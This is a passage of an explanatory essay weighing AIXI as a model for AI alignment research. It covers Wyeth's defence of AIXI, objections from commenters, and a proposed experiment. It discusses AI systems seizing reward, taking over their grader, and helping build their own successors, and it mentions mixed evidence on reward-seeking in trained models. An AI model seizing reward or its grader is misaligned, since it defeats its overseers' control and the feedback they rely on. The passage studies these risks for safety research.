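Wyeth first said the goal was to rebut nearly all criticisms of AIXI, and later called that a drastic overstatement. Wyeth now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. For example, the claim that AIXI cannot model self-improvement does not specify which approximations of AIXI would fail to improve themselves, or what change would let them succeed. Computer scientists who study the difficulty of problems routinely turn such obstacles into theorems. Wyeth thinks alignment researchers should do the same, because knowing exactly where AIXI fails would teach them something about the obstacle itself.

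Wyeth responds to the Pareto result and the bad priors that go with it by arguing that a choice of universal machine always includes some knowledge about the world, so a bad choice can naturally mislead the agent. Wyeth adds that AIXI's refusal to explore may be sensible, and that a teacher can still correct it.

Wyeth also worries that each group of theorists has built its own mathematics. Most of them know AIXI at least slightly, so it is a natural common ground. Cohen and colleagues give a similar reason for starting from AIXI in their work on the boxed agent. They argue that "future AI" is too vague to analyse formally, so researchers must substitute a well-defined algorithm to avoid hand-waving. Yudkowsky also valued AIXI in 2003 for being well defined, but he used it to expose bad plans, while Cohen and colleagues use it to build better ones.

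Wyeth's newer argument is about which parts of an AI system its designers can inspect or change. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth compares universal AI with other approaches.

| Approach | What designers work with | Wyeth's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams of incentives | A diagram of the agent's situation | Researchers may assume that the agent represents the world in the same way |
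| Assistance games, in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping | The person, as a basic part of the model | The machine deals with a terminal, and nobody knows how to define the goals of a terminal |
| Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn | The fine structure of the network, mainly through its training data | Nobody knows which fine structure would produce the right behaviour |
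| Natural latents, a search for concepts that a model uses to describe the world | Very little at first, then the model's own concepts | It targets a central problem, but progress will be hard |
| Universal AI | A predictor whose workings are mostly hidden, and a reward signal | Reinforcement learning produces no explicit planner |

Pretraining gives developers of language models a predictor, and later training supplies a reward, which is roughly what the last row describes. Safety methods designed for AIXI need little more than this. Developers might make a system short-sighted by training it only on short-term feedback, or make it cautious by having several models flag unfamiliar situations. Neither method requires anyone to find a representation of human values inside a network.

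This is the best argument for the approach, though Wyeth warns that career incentives may favour a positive view of AIXI.

### The case against

AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so the model doesn't explain how training gives a network one goal rather than another. The commenter who raised this objection likes idealised models and wants theorists to combine AIXI with modern theories of how networks learn. Wyeth agrees that there seems to be a major obstacle, at least to thinking clearly about the subject.

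Another reader objected that AIXI's goal directly concerns the future. This reader wanted a machine to act on what people, as they are now, would want it to do at this moment. Wyeth answered that AIXI seeks reward because of the period in which it was devised, and that theorists can give the agent many other goals. Choosing a goal that matches human values is still about as hard as the whole alignment problem, but AIXI separates that choice from the problem of learning about the world. That separation helps only if developers can install the goal they choose, and the objection about training casts doubt on whether they can.

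Another objection to Wyeth's emphasis on control rather than alignment is that it postpones the hard part, because somebody must eventually decide what a powerful system should aim for. Wyeth would have the system keep asking people until that became clear, and doubts the alternatives. Researchers who try to shape a network's values through training must pick out the right way for it to generalise, perhaps on the first attempt, and Wyeth does not see how they would recognise it. Those doubts make gradual control more attractive, but they do not show that it would work on a system much more capable than the people it consults.

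The two sides also disagree about self-improvement. Wyeth argues that people may not need a theory of it for systems below human level, and that even a modestly superhuman aligned system would put them in a much stronger position. A commenter pointed out that this skips systems at about human level, which could join teams of engineers and help build their own successors, testing each change on a copy. The commenter is right that a theory of one agent rewriting itself would miss much of this process, but that is a problem for MIRI's work on self-modification as well as for AIXI.

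### What would settle the dispute

The two sides have not agreed on a test, but given their arguments, some of the same results should matter to both. If one of the small repairs Wyeth has in mind led to a computable agent that protected its hardware and coped with copies of itself, that result would answer much of MIRI's criticism. Wyeth also hopes for a proof that straightforward approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, which would support the critics.

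Testing the objection about goals requires experiments on trained systems. If capable systems from many different training runs pursued reward even in unfamiliar situations, and took safe opportunities to seize it, AIXI would be a good guide to their behavior. If they passed up opportunities they clearly understood, AIXI's critics would have the better case. The evidence from o3 and Olmo 3 is mixed, and neither experiment gave a model the chance to take over its grader.

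Safety methods based on AIXI also have to work in practice. When the hosts of Hear This Idea asked for a problem that had proved hard to solve, Cohen described trying to build a pessimistic reinforcement learner. It used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty. Cohen was trying to make them run faster while still predicting future reward well, but something wasn't working. Wyeth hopes to test practical methods of this kind soon, and both sides would learn more from how they perform on large networks than from another argument about the ideal agent.
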